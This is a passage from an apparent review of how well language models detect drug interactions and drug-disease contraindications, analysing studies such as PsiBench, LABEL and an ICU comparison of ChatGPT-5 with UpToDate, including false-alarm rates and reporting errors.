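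A model may also have both facts right and confuse which drug acts on which. Riyazat and colleagues found that one model, trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, changed its answer about the type or direction of the interaction in 51.4% of cases when they reversed the order of the two drugs. Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably catch such errors. In the researchers' own model, which performed better, the written reasoning and the final answer disagreed for 34% to 56% of pairs, depending on the test.

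Even a correct chain of reasoning gives only the direction of the change, not its size. If other enzymes can also break down drug B, blocking one of them may have little effect.

### Recalling the facts and joining them

In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) tested recall and reasoning separately. They used a database that traces each drug's effect on a disease as a chain of steps through proteins and processes. They described imaginary patients in whom one link was missing, reversed or new, and asked five models whether the drug would work. The models were right 86% to 97% of the time when the prompt included the normal chain, but only 60% to 77% when they had to recall it.

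The models therefore seem to be worse at recalling how drugs act than at reasoning from that information. But the comparison slightly overstates how well they reason, because the prompt supplied only the relevant chain. A model working from memory also has to decide which of a drug's many effects matter.

The models did worst when the change was in the middle of the chain. Working from memory, they identified the effect of a missing or reversed middle link only 16% to 41% of the time. The scoring was strict. The models often answered that the drug would be partly blocked, which was marked wrong even though some drugs do have a second route to the disease. Counting that answer as correct raises the scores to between 55% and 85%, and Mohan and Karaletsos think the true accuracy lies between the strict and lenient scores.

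The study covered one drug and one disease, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But drug interactions pose the same difficulty, because a doctor who asks about voriconazole and axitinib names only the drugs, and the model has to identify the enzyme that links them.

### Eighteen models given genes and molecular structures

In *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025) tested 18 models on 1,090 drug pairs, half of which DrugBank records as interacting. For each pair, the prompt gave the drugs' names, their molecular structures written as text, and the organisms and genes they target, but not what each drug does to a gene's product. The models had to answer "interaction" or "no interaction".

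Without extra training, the models' mean sensitivity was 0.55, but the mean conceals very different behaviour. Because half the pairs were interactions, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so specificity can be worked out from the published figures:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 93% | 74% |
| Gemma2 27B | 56% | 90% | 73% |
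| GPT-4o | 57% | 72% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 6% | 88% | 47% |

Llama-3.2 answered "interaction" almost every time, and Granite almost never did. Neither did better than a coin toss.

De Vito and colleagues then fine-tuned five models, meaning they trained them further on 1,000 example pairs, and tested them on pairs from 13 other interaction lists. They highlight Phi-3.5, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which reached a sensitivity of 0.978 and an accuracy of 0.919.

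Those two figures appear to use different averages. The sensitivity gives each list equal weight, whereas 0.919 matches the accuracy when each pair has equal weight. Phi-3.5 is less accurate than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, when lists are weighted equally (0.881 against 0.918), but more accurate when pairs are (0.919 against about 0.90). Weighting pairs equally is fairer, since one of the lists contained only four pairs. Phi-3.5 also learned from 1,000 examples, while the logistic regression had almost two million.

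### What the balanced data hides

The headline figures imply a specificity of about 0.86. About 87% of the warnings from a model with these figures are correct when half of all pairs interact, but only 27% would be correct if one pair in 20 interacted.

The choice of harmless pairs may also have made the test easier. These were pairs that none of the sources recorded as interacting, and they seem to come from across DrugBank, which includes experimental compounds, while the interacting pairs came from lists made largely for clinical use. A model could therefore have scored well partly by recognising which drugs are in common use.

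The tests also did not exclude drugs seen in training. De Vito and colleagues removed pairs already in their DrugBank data from the 13 lists, so the test pairs were new, but either drug in a pair could have appeared in training with a different partner. Many of the test drugs probably did not appear in training, which used only 1,000 pairs, but the study did not score them separately. The same filtering left no usable pairs from a fourteenth list, of high-priority interactions, so the fine-tuned models were not tested on the list that matters most to patients.

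### Drugs held out of training

A model trained on many interacting pairs that include the same drug can learn to warn about that drug indiscriminately, as ChatGPT-3.5 apparently did with clarithromycin. Liang and colleagues prevented this by withholding a fifth of their drugs entirely from fine-tuning. A fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters had an AUC of 0.92 on pairs where it had trained on both drugs and 0.76 where it had trained on neither. The AUC of DeepDDI, an older specialised program, fell from 0.997 to 0.67.

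Success with unfamiliar drugs depended mostly on whether DrugBank recorded a direct link between them, such as an enzyme that one drug blocks and the other needs. The Llama model found about 90% of interactions with such a link. Without one, it found only 40% of interactions that changed a drug's level and 62% of those that changed a drug's effect.

About two-thirds of the interactions in the database, such as the one between aspirin and warfarin, have no recorded link. Aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping, and warfarin reduces the supply of clotting factors. Both make bleeding more likely, but they act on different proteins, so a model has to trace each drug's effects separately to find the one they share.

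Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the links. When they replaced the names of enzymes and other proteins with placeholders, its AUC fell by 8 points for linked interactions that change a drug's level. Hiding the drugs' names instead caused no drop. This is good evidence that the model's answers depended on the links, but weaker evidence that it reasoned about them. The prompt listed each drug's enzymes, apparently without indicating which drug blocked the enzyme and which needed it, so noticing the same name in both lists may have been enough.

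Riyazat and colleagues set a harder task, in which every pair interacted and the model had to identify the type of interaction. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for seven types:

| Model | Random pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| MARD, with 7 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.54 |

"Unfamiliar" refers to MARD's training data, so it means little for the other two models, which had no training on this task. MARD kept its accuracy on new pairs, but each prompt included up to five similar pairs with known answers. Without them, its score on random pairs fell from 0.53 to 0.18. It evidently relied heavily on analogy with similar drugs, which helps less when a drug resembles no other.

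### Where models store drug facts

Researchers can also study the inference by looking inside a model. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and the medical model OpenBioLLM. The models identified which of two compounds belonged to a given drug class with accuracies of 90% and 92%.

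The researchers used activation patching. They asked the model a question, such as which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor (a drug that narrows blood vessels), and saved its internal activity. They then changed the drug class in the question so that the other compound became correct, and copied parts of the saved activity into this second run. If the answer shifts back towards the original one, the copied part carries information that affects the answer.

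The largest effects came from roughly the first ten of the 32 layers, at the words naming the drug class. They were strongest in the middle of the name, whereas earlier work on general facts had pointed to the last part. But copying early-layer activity at those words is nearly the same as restoring the original words. The experiment may therefore show where the model processes the class name more than where it stores facts about the drugs.

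Khwaja and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's activity to tell opposite drug classes apart. The classifiers did poorly with the activity for single fragments of a name, but almost perfectly with the activity summed over the whole name, even before the first layer. The researchers conclude that the meaning is spread across the name. However, different names have different sums before the model has processed anything, so a classifier could separate them without any pharmacological information.

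The study did not cover individual drugs, the enzymes that clear them or how a model joins two facts. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model about voriconazole and axitinib, replacing its internal representation of CYP3A4 with that of an unrelated enzyme, and checking whether the warning disappears. If it did, the model would be using the enzyme to reach its answer, but if the warning stayed, the model might have memorised the pair.

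### Three drugs at once

There is very little evidence on interactions that need three drugs. *MixRx* (Surana, Saidock and Chacon, 2026) tested whether models could classify combinations of several drugs as additive, synergistic (stronger together than the sum of their effects) or antagonistic (weaker). The best model, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, averaged 81.5%. These labels don't show whether a combination harms the patient, because synergy is often the aim in cancer treatment, the study's focus.

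No published study appears to test whether a model can find a danger that exists only when all three drugs are taken together. The kidney example from three prescribers would be a poor test by itself, because the interaction has a famous name and a model could recall it. Researchers would need less familiar combinations, and would have to ask about each pair as well as all three drugs. They would also need reference standards for three-drug interactions, and almost none exist.

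### Newly approved drugs

Withholding a drug from fine-tuning only imitates testing on a new drug. All the drugs in Liang and colleagues' study had already been approved, so the underlying models' original training data may have included information about them. The researchers checked for this and found that the fine-tuned model was no better at finding interactions for older drugs than for newer ones, which is mildly reassuring.

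A model can't recall which enzymes clear a drug that reached the market after the model's training ended, so someone has to supply that information, for instance from the drug's label. Mohan and Karaletsos's results suggest that models would then reason fairly well, though nobody seems to have tested this on recently approved drugs.

Old database releases offer a more realistic test. Liang and colleagues compared several versions of DrugBank and found that 0.5% to 4% of the drug pairs not listed as interactions in one version were listed in a later one. Researchers could give a model only the facts available at the earlier date and check whether it ranks those pairs above the other unlisted pairs.

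### From a possible interaction to a harmful one

Even a model that predicted every DrugBank entry would not show which interactions matter to patients. The 1,900 drugs in Liang and colleagues' data form about 1.8 million pairs, and DrugBank records an interaction for 565,731 of them, or 31%. At that rate, a patient on ten drugs, which form 45 pairs, would have about 14 interactions, but most such patients experience far fewer harmful ones.

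Researchers can't have studied more than a small fraction of those pairs in people. Many of DrugBank's entries are presumably inferences from the drugs' known properties. If so, a model that predicts them is partly repeating those inferences. Its agreement with DrugBank would show that it can apply the same rules, but not that the rules predict harm.

Showing that an interaction matters takes further evidence. For a pair like voriconazole and axitinib, researchers would measure how much voriconazole raises axitinib levels, then check whether patients at those levels have more side effects or need a lower dose. Riyazat and colleagues therefore want a pharmacist or doctor to treat each of their model's answers as a hypothesis and verify it independently.

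## Matching drugs to the patient's other conditions

A drug–condition conflict often involves a disease that the drug's prescriber does not treat. A family doctor might prescribe the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for a urinary infection in a patient who sees a neurologist for myasthenia gravis. *Potentially inappropriate drug use in myasthenia gravis* describes how this autoimmune disease disrupts signals from nerves to muscles, which can weaken even the muscles used for swallowing and breathing. Ciprofloxacin may worsen the weakness, possibly because it resembles quinine and related compounds that block these signals. A model that can list every drug that interacts with ciprofloxacin will still miss this conflict unless it has also learned about the disease.

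The official US label, the FDA's *CIPRO IV (ciprofloxacin) injection, for intravenous use*, has a boxed warning at the top against using the drug in patients with myasthenia gravis. But its "Contraindications" section lists only allergy to this class of antibiotics and use with the muscle relaxant tizanidine. The evidence is also weaker than the warning's prominence suggests. *Overview of Side-Effects of Antibacterial Fluoroquinolones* cites 37 reported cases and a later study that could not confirm the link in 894 prescriptions to people with the disease. *Fluoroquinolone Prescribing in Primary Care* still recommends generally avoiding these antibiotics in such patients.

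### How often ordinary text mentions contraindications

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, investigated whether models miss such conflicts because ordinary text rarely mentions them. For each of 574 drugs, they randomly chose three indications (diseases the drug treats) and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a database of links between drugs, diseases and genes. They looked for each disease's name in the drug's Wikipedia article and in up to 40 research abstracts from PubMed. Half the abstracts came from a search about treatment and half from a search about harm, so that the search would not favour benefits. They also searched the FDA labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs.

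| Text | Indications found | Contraindications found | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The odds of finding a fact are the share found divided by the share not found. The within-drug odds ratio compares the odds for a drug's indications with the odds for the same drug's contraindications. For each drug, the researchers multiply the number of indications found by the number of contraindications not found, then add up these products across all drugs. They do the same for contraindications found and indications not found, and divide the first total by the second. The full formula also divides each product by the drug's number of facts, but this cancels out because every drug here has six.

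Suppose the text on drug A mentions two of its three indications and one of its three contraindications. Multiplying mentioned indications by unmentioned contraindications gives 2 × 2 = 4, and multiplying unmentioned indications by mentioned contraindications gives 1 × 1 = 1. If the text on drug B mentions one of three indications and one of three contraindications, both products are 2. The odds ratio is then (4 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 2. A famous drug whose text mentions all six facts adds nothing to either total, and neither does an obscure drug whose text mentions none.

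Part of the gap arises because PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article can't mention them all. Rayeed and colleagues also ran a regression that holds the number of listed facts constant. Its coefficient for Wikipedia and PubMed together implies an odds ratio of about 1.4, well below 2.19 but still unlikely to be due to chance.

The search matched condition names strictly. PrimeKG records ciprofloxacin's conflict as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", so the boxed warning about "myasthenia gravis" did not count as a match. Accepting broader terms would still not have closed the gap. In a separate sample, doing so raised the share of indications found in Wikipedia from 19% to 35%, but the share of contraindications only from 7% to 9%.

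### Warnings that are not prohibitions

Most of PrimeKG's "contraindications" are milder than the term suggests. Four people read a sample of the matching sentences from Wikipedia and FDA labels and found that only 10% to 11% of those about contraindications prohibited the drug outright, while 82% to 83% were warnings or precautions. Some only described side effects. For example, a sentence about the painkiller ketorolac raising the risk of a heart attack counted as support for a contraindication in patients who have had one.

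This makes the balanced result for FDA labels less impressive, because labels contain long lists of side effects. When Rayeed and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentences and counted only outright prohibitions, the labels contained 2.2% of the contraindications and 18.9% of the indications. Labels are still a much better source of warnings than Wikipedia, but software has to search the whole document. The "Contraindications" section alone contained 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications, and searching only that section would miss ciprofloxacin's warning about myasthenia gravis.

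### What small models remember

Rayeed and colleagues next tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 600 indications and 600 contraindications. Without access to reference material, the models chose among five diseases for each question, so guessing would score 20%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on indications and from 22.2% to 27.2% on contraindications.

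The wrong options were random diseases, which may have made the indication questions easier. Knowing only that ciprofloxacin is an antibiotic is enough to rule out depression as its use, but helps little in deciding which patients should avoid it. The researchers therefore ran a harder test, with wrong options closely related to the right answer where possible. They also let the models answer "Not enough information to tell".

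| Model | Indications correct | Contraindications correct | Contraindications declined | Contraindications correct, when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% | 0.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.0% | 33.0% | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 12.8% | 67.5% | 39.4% |

All four models did worse on contraindications, but they differed greatly in how readily they answered. Granite was right more often than OLMo when it did answer, although its overall score was far lower. Declining to answer was sometimes defensible, because the questions asked in which disease the drug "must not be given", while most of the underlying facts were only warnings.

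When the wrong options are closely related to the correct one, a model can also be marked wrong for an answer that contains what a doctor would need. The ciprofloxacin question offered several forms of myasthenia, and Qwen2.5-7B made an error by choosing "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia" instead of "adult-onset myasthenia gravis".

### When the model can read the fact

Rayeed and colleagues repeated the harder questions with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed in the prompt. When the passage mentioned the right disease, the three larger models in the table gained 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. The researchers conclude that models use written facts about a drug's safety just as well as written facts about its benefits.

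The final scores don't support that conclusion. Even when the passage mentioned the disease, the three models averaged only 46% on contraindications, against 88% on indications. They declined to answer 42% of those contraindication questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which hardly ever declined without a passage, scored 71%, so the passages evidently contained enough to identify the right option in most cases. The larger models may have failed to treat a warning as a prohibition, or may have declined too readily.

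### Whether missing text explains missing knowledge

Rayeed and colleagues attribute the models' failures to the lack of safety facts in ordinary text, though they acknowledge showing only a correlation. If this were the main cause, models should do about equally well on indications and contraindications that the text does mention. But Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 84.2% of the indications found in Wikipedia and only 40.0% of the contraindications. Wikipedia contained just 40 of the contraindications tested, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%, but even 55% is far below 84.2%.

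The same data show how little equal coverage would achieve. Wikipedia mentioned 16.8% of the indications in this test and 6.7% of the contraindications. The model scored 26.2% on contraindications that Wikipedia did not mention. If Wikipedia had mentioned 16.8% of contraindications too, and the model had done as well on the added ones as on those already there, its accuracy would have been:

0.168 × 40.0% + 0.832 × 26.2% = 28.5%

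That is little more than one point above its actual score, while the gap between indications and contraindications was 22.7 points.

Missing text could still matter more than this calculation suggests, because the calculation counts one mention the same as thousands. An article usually opens with what a drug treats, and many other documents repeat it, whereas a warning may appear once in a long list. But Rayeed and colleagues searched only text about drugs, and advice on what to avoid in myasthenia gravis may be more common in articles about the disease. FDA labels are also public, so the models may have seen many of these warnings in training.

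Rayeed and colleagues suggest, as a next step, counting how often each drug appears with each disease in OLMo-2's training data, which is public, and checking whether the model's accuracy rises with the count. An experiment would be more convincing, such as training a model further on the warnings for half of a set of drugs and checking whether it improves more on those drugs than on the others.

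### Sending safety questions to drug labels

Rayeed and colleagues recommend routing, in which a system answers questions about benefits from general text and questions about safety from FDA labels or structured databases. They tested labels on 346 contraindication questions by replacing the Wikipedia and PubMed passage with one from the label. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 questions where the label mentioned the condition, but fell by 4.9 points on the other 211. The net gain was 3.2 points (95% confidence interval, −0.4 to 6.6).

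The researchers extracted each passage from the text around mentions of the correct answer, which a system taking the same quiz couldn't do without knowing the answer. But in a clinic, software with access to the patient's diagnoses can search a drug's label for "myasthenia gravis". Deciding what to do when the search finds nothing is harder, because a missing warning doesn't show that the drug is safe.

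Finding the relevant passage matters even for stronger models. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA reviewers to write questions about 700 drug labels, covering all kinds of facts, not only contraindications. On questions that needed one section of the label, GPT-5.1 answered 34% correctly from memory, 55% with the whole label and 81% with only the relevant passage. Claude Opus scored 37%, 56% and 79%. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did nearly as well with the relevant passage (78%), so some of the remaining errors may come from the questions or the scoring.

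Short, structured entries avoid much of this searching. Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, gave GPT-4o-mini entries from an official Korean database, each covering a single restriction. The model's accuracy rose from between 49% and 57%, depending on the type of question, to 87% on drugs to avoid in pregnancy and 94% on drugs unsuitable for children. The study did not cover conflicts with diseases.

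### Evidence from larger models

The Qwen2.5 models' scores are weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger and newer. Even within the series the trend is unclear, since accuracy on contraindications rose by 3.3 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters while accuracy on indications fell by 1 point. The scarcity of contraindications in ordinary text is a more general finding, but larger training sets that include drug labels and textbooks may contain many more of them.

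Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MHGraphBench*, tested larger models on questions drawn from the psychiatric part of PrimeKG. The OpenAI models also did much worse on contraindications:

| Model | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 31.8% |

The figures combine several types of question, so they can't be compared with a single rate for random guessing. No expert checked the questions, and PrimeKG's loose use of "contraindication" probably lowered the scores. In one task, for example, the models classified a drug–disease pair as an indication, a contraindication, an off-label (unapproved) use or none of these. For a pair with only a mild warning, "none" is a reasonable answer. GPT-5.2 had the best overall score on this task but the lowest of the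 five models in the table, which leaves out pairs with no recorded link. That would happen if it often answered "none".

*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-35B could tell from laboratory results and X-ray reports if drugs were contraindicated for real intensive-care patients. The model's balanced accuracy was 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Its AUC was 0.61 to 0.65, which suggests that it had some relevant knowledge but a poorly placed threshold for calling a drug contraindicated. Adding PrimeKG's list of the drug's contraindications raised balanced accuracy to 75% when the condition appeared in a report and 64% when it appeared in laboratory values. PrimeKG also supplied the correct answers, so the improvement shows that the model could match a patient to a list, but not that the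 list was clinically right.

Checkers can also miss conflicts because the diagnoses they normally read are incomplete. Du and colleagues examined 28,582 intensive-care stays. In 29.9% of them, a laboratory result pointed to a problem, such as poor kidney function, that was absent from the coded diagnoses, and the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. Many of these prescriptions may have been deliberate, since intensive-care doctors often have to accept such risks.

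Leading models vary widely in how well they account for contraindications when they write full answers instead of answering multiple-choice questions. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, their scores for contraindication awareness ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%, while their scores for recognising urgent cases ranged only from 88.7% to 100%. A model may score low because it lacks information about a contraindication or because it leaves that information out of its answer.

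## False alarms, severity grades and disagreement over the right answer

Suppose that two of the 45 drug pairs in a ten-drug regimen are dangerous, and that a model judges each pair with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On average it will give 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct warnings and 43 × 0.05 = 2.15 false ones, so slightly more than half of its warnings will be wrong. In general, if p is the share of pairs that are dangerous:

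positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here p is 2/45, so 47% of warnings are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 48%, because it would not reduce the false alarms from the 43 harmless pairs. The model would need a specificity of 99.5% for 90% of its warnings to be correct.

If a model wrongly flags 5% of safe drug pairs, about 90% of patients taking ten drugs with no dangerous pair would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ for the 45 pairs, if the errors are independent). A patient taking 15 drugs with no dangerous pair would get about five false alarms on average, because 15 drugs form 105 pairs.

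### How often clinicians dismiss warnings

Conventional interaction checkers also warn too often, and clinicians dismiss most alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors overrode 92% of them and went ahead with the order. De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, in *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs*, cite override rates between 43.7% and 97% for medication alerts. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the reasons for overrides.

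An override doesn't prove the alert was wrong. The most common reasons for overriding an alert in Medina were that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. These doctors apparently accepted the warning and kept both drugs, which is often the right response to a moderate interaction.

The larger risk is that clinicians who see many false alerts start to dismiss them automatically and then overlook the true ones, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes. In the introduction to their systematic review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) call the alert software's accuracy variable and its effect on patient outcomes unproven. A language model that warned more often than a checker could easily make matters worse.

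### 726 alerts in intensive care

Ceylan and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with the interaction checker in UpToDate, a medical reference service. The checker uses the same letter grades as Lexidrug. Both tools received the same drug lists for 101 adults in intensive care at a hospital in Bursa, Turkey, in September 2025. Although the prompt asked only for interactions graded D or X, ChatGPT-5 produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient.

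| Grade in UpToDate | ChatGPT-5 graded D | ChatGPT-5 graded X | Total | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 12 | 21 | 3% |
| D | 41 | 18 | 59 | 8% |
| C | 234 | 28 | 262 | 36% |
| B | 32 | 3 | 35 | 5% |
| No listed interaction | 323 | 26 | 349 | 48% |
| Total | 639 | 87 | 726 | 100% |

Only 80 alerts, or 11%, matched a D or X interaction in UpToDate. Of the other 646, 349 concerned combinations for which UpToDate listed no interaction. In the oral-surgery study, by contrast, nearly all of ChatGPT-5's false alarms were only one letter grade too high.

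The table includes only the pairs that ChatGPT-5 flagged, so the model's specificity can only be estimated roughly. The patients took 8.2 drugs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, which implies (8.2² + 2.7² − 8.2)/2 ≈ 33 pairs per patient, or about 3,350 in total. About 3,240 of these were neither D nor X in UpToDate, and ChatGPT-5 flagged 646 of them, so its specificity per pair was about 80%. It found 59 of the 84 D interactions, a sensitivity of 70%. Both figures are well below the 95% in the example above.

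Ceylan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-5 warned too often because it had no information about the patients' kidneys, livers or other illnesses. But UpToDate's checker also lacked this information and gave far fewer serious warnings from the same lists.

The counting rules may explain some of the 349 alerts that matched no listed interaction. When the researchers recorded UpToDate's results, they left out deliberate combinations, such as two or three drugs for epilepsy or high blood pressure. Neurological disorders accounted for 29% of admissions, so several patients probably took more than one epilepsy drug. If ChatGPT-5 flagged such a combination, the researchers may have counted the alert as unmatched.

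### What the published sensitivity measures

The study's abstract gives ChatGPT-5 a sensitivity of 69.8%, a specificity of 52.4%, a positive predictive value of 81.5% and a negative predictive value of 36.7%. These figures measure only whether ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate chose the same letter, not how well ChatGPT-5 detected interactions. Ceylan and colleagues left out the 17 patients for whom UpToDate found no D or X interaction. For the other 84, they treated D as the positive result and X as the negative one.

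| | ChatGPT-5: D | ChatGPT-5: X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpToDate: D | 44 | 10 | 54 |
| UpToDate: X | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Total | 63 | 21 | 84 |

The paper also appears to have reported predictive values as sensitivity and specificity. With UpToDate as the reference standard, sensitivity is the share of its 54 D patients whom ChatGPT-5 also graded D, which is 44/54 = 81.5%. The published 69.8% is 44/63, the positive predictive value. Specificity is 11/30 = 36.7%, and the published 52.4% is 11/21, the negative predictive value. With only two grades, the area under the curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it should be 0.59, not 0.61. The accuracy of 65.5% and the kappa of 0.19 are correct because they don't depend on which tool is the reference.

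The swap makes little practical difference, but reading these figures as measures of detection matters more. Ceylan and colleagues interpret the 81.5% as a sign that many of the flagged interactions were clinically relevant, but in their table of alerts, 11% of the flagged interactions matched a D or X interaction.

The 17 excluded patients provide a better test of false alarms. ChatGPT-5 gave every one of them at least one D or X alert, so its specificity per patient was 0 out of 17. It also gave an alert to each of the other 84, so it was no better at picking out the patients who needed attention than a program that warned about everybody.

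The paper is also inconsistent about how many patients had interactions. It reports a median of 0 UpToDate interactions per patient, which means that at least 51 of the 101 patients had none, but it also reports that 84 patients had at least one D or X interaction. These figures can't both be right if they refer to the same interactions.

The table of alerts looks more reliable, because its 80 matches and the 25 missed D interactions add up to 105, close to the 111 implied by the paper's mean of 1.1 interactions per patient.

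### When databases disagree

Some of ChatGPT-5's apparent false alarms may be real interactions that UpToDate doesn't list. Ceylan and colleagues call UpToDate a comparator, not a definitive standard, and other databases differ from each other. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* (Suriyapakorn, Chairat and colleagues, 2019) used two databases to check for interactions involving 84 drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and related conditions. Micromedex, a subscription service, listed 724 interacting pairs, and Drugs.com, which is free, listed 1,122. Of the 1,285 pairs listed in at least one database, only 481 (37%) had the same severity in both.

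The databases disagreed about amiloride, a diuretic, taken with olmesartan, a blood pressure drug. Both drugs can raise potassium. Drugs.com graded the interaction major, but Micromedex didn't list it, so a model's warning about the pair would count as a false alarm if judged against Micromedex alone. The paper's list of the sharpest disagreements doesn't include amiloride with losartan or valsartan, which act in the same way as olmesartan. Micromedex's omission of the olmesartan pair may therefore have been an oversight rather than a judgement that the pair was safe.

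The 37% makes the databases look further apart on serious interactions than they were. In 504 of the 804 disagreements, Drugs.com graded a pair moderate and Micromedex didn't list it. In another 22, Micromedex graded the pair contraindicated and Drugs.com, which has no such grade, called it major. Differences in drug names also created some false disagreements. Micromedex recorded certain interactions of the beta-blocker metoprolol under two of its salts, while Drugs.com used the plain name, so three interactions that both databases graded major appear in the paper as nine disagreements.

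Suriyapakorn and colleagues report a kappa of −0.055 between the two databases, which would mean agreement slightly worse than chance. Their calculation leaves out the pairs that neither database lists, about 2,200 of the 3,486 possible pairs among the 84 drugs. Including those pairs, and treating "contraindicated" and "major" as one grade, raises kappa to about 0.46.

Disagreement between databases explains only a small part of ChatGPT-5's results. Drugs.com had no entry for 12% of the pairs that Micromedex graded major or contraindicated (18 of 155), and Micromedex had no entry for 7% of those that Drugs.com graded major (9 of 130). By contrast, UpToDate had no entry for 48% of ChatGPT-5's D and X alerts. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the studies covered different drugs and databases.

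Some checkers have bigger gaps than these. Morte-Romea and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which the software found between 26% and 100% of the interactions tested. They also compared seven programs, including Lexicomp, which served as the reference. All seven listed an interaction between rifampicin and apixaban, but only three listed one between the antibiotic linezolid and metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug.

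The choice of reference database can also change a model's score. In Al-Ashwal and colleagues' 2023 study, the accuracy of Bing AI, which often looked up Drugs.com, fell from 89% to 79% when a subscription database replaced Drugs.com as the reference. ChatGPT-3.5's specificity barely changed, from 39% to 37%, so it had many false alarms with either database.

Pharmacists also raise many concerns that a database doesn't support. *Analysis of interaction risks of patients with polypharmacy and the pharmacist interventions* covers 531 interactions that Hungarian community pharmacists suspected during medication reviews. UpToDate's Lexicomp database graded 15% of them D or X and listed no known interaction for 31%. Of the interactions ChatGPT-5 reported, Lexicomp graded 11% D or X and listed no known interaction for 48%. The pharmacists were looking for any clinically relevant problem, but ChatGPT-5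 had instructions to report only D and X interactions, so it did worse than the small difference between 15% and 11% suggests.

Experts could estimate how many of ChatGPT-5's 349 unmatched alerts describe real dangers by reviewing a random sample, mixed with alerts from UpToDate, without knowing which tool produced each one. If they judged a third of the unmatched alerts to be serious, about 116 more would count as correct and ChatGPT-5's positive predictive value would rise from 11% to 27%. Even if they accepted all 349, the value would reach only 59%, because the other alerts counted as wrong are for pairs that UpToDate lists but grades B or C.

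### Hospital safety tests and reports of harm

*A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) introduces PsiBench, a set of 492 medication scenarios in 11 safety categories, written by clinical pharmacology experts rather than taken from a database. These experts' work underlies an annual test that more than 2,000 US hospitals use to check their electronic ordering systems. In 311 scenarios, the right response is an alert. The other 181 require none, including 41 in which an alert would be excessive.

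In April 2026, the researchers ran 40 models from ten companies three times on every scenario. Sensitivity ranged from 81.4% to 100%, and specificity from 6.1% to 81.8%. Three models caught every dangerous order but had specificities below 25%, and the paper calls them indistinguishable from a program that always gives an alert.

The F1 score barely penalises false alarms here, because nearly two-thirds of the scenarios need an alert. A program that always gave an alert would have an F1 of 77.5%, only one point below the lowest-scoring model's 78.5%. The lowest F1, accuracy and specificity are all consistent with one model having flagged all 311 dangerous orders and 170 of the 181 safe ones.

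PsiBench therefore also reports results in separate tiers. One contains 50 potentially fatal orders and 48 safe decoys, another covers the remaining 394 scenarios, and the third checks whether the model gave the right category of alert. The third tier matters because a model that always warns will often be right to warn but give the wrong reason.

OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 had the highest F1 scores, at 92.3% and 92.2%. Both were already a year old, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at deciding when to warn. At the highest specificity in the study, 81.8%, a model would still raise about eight false alarms for the patient with 43 harmless pairs. The actual number may be lower, since PsiBench's safe scenarios include decoys and are probably harder to judge than a typical harmless pair.

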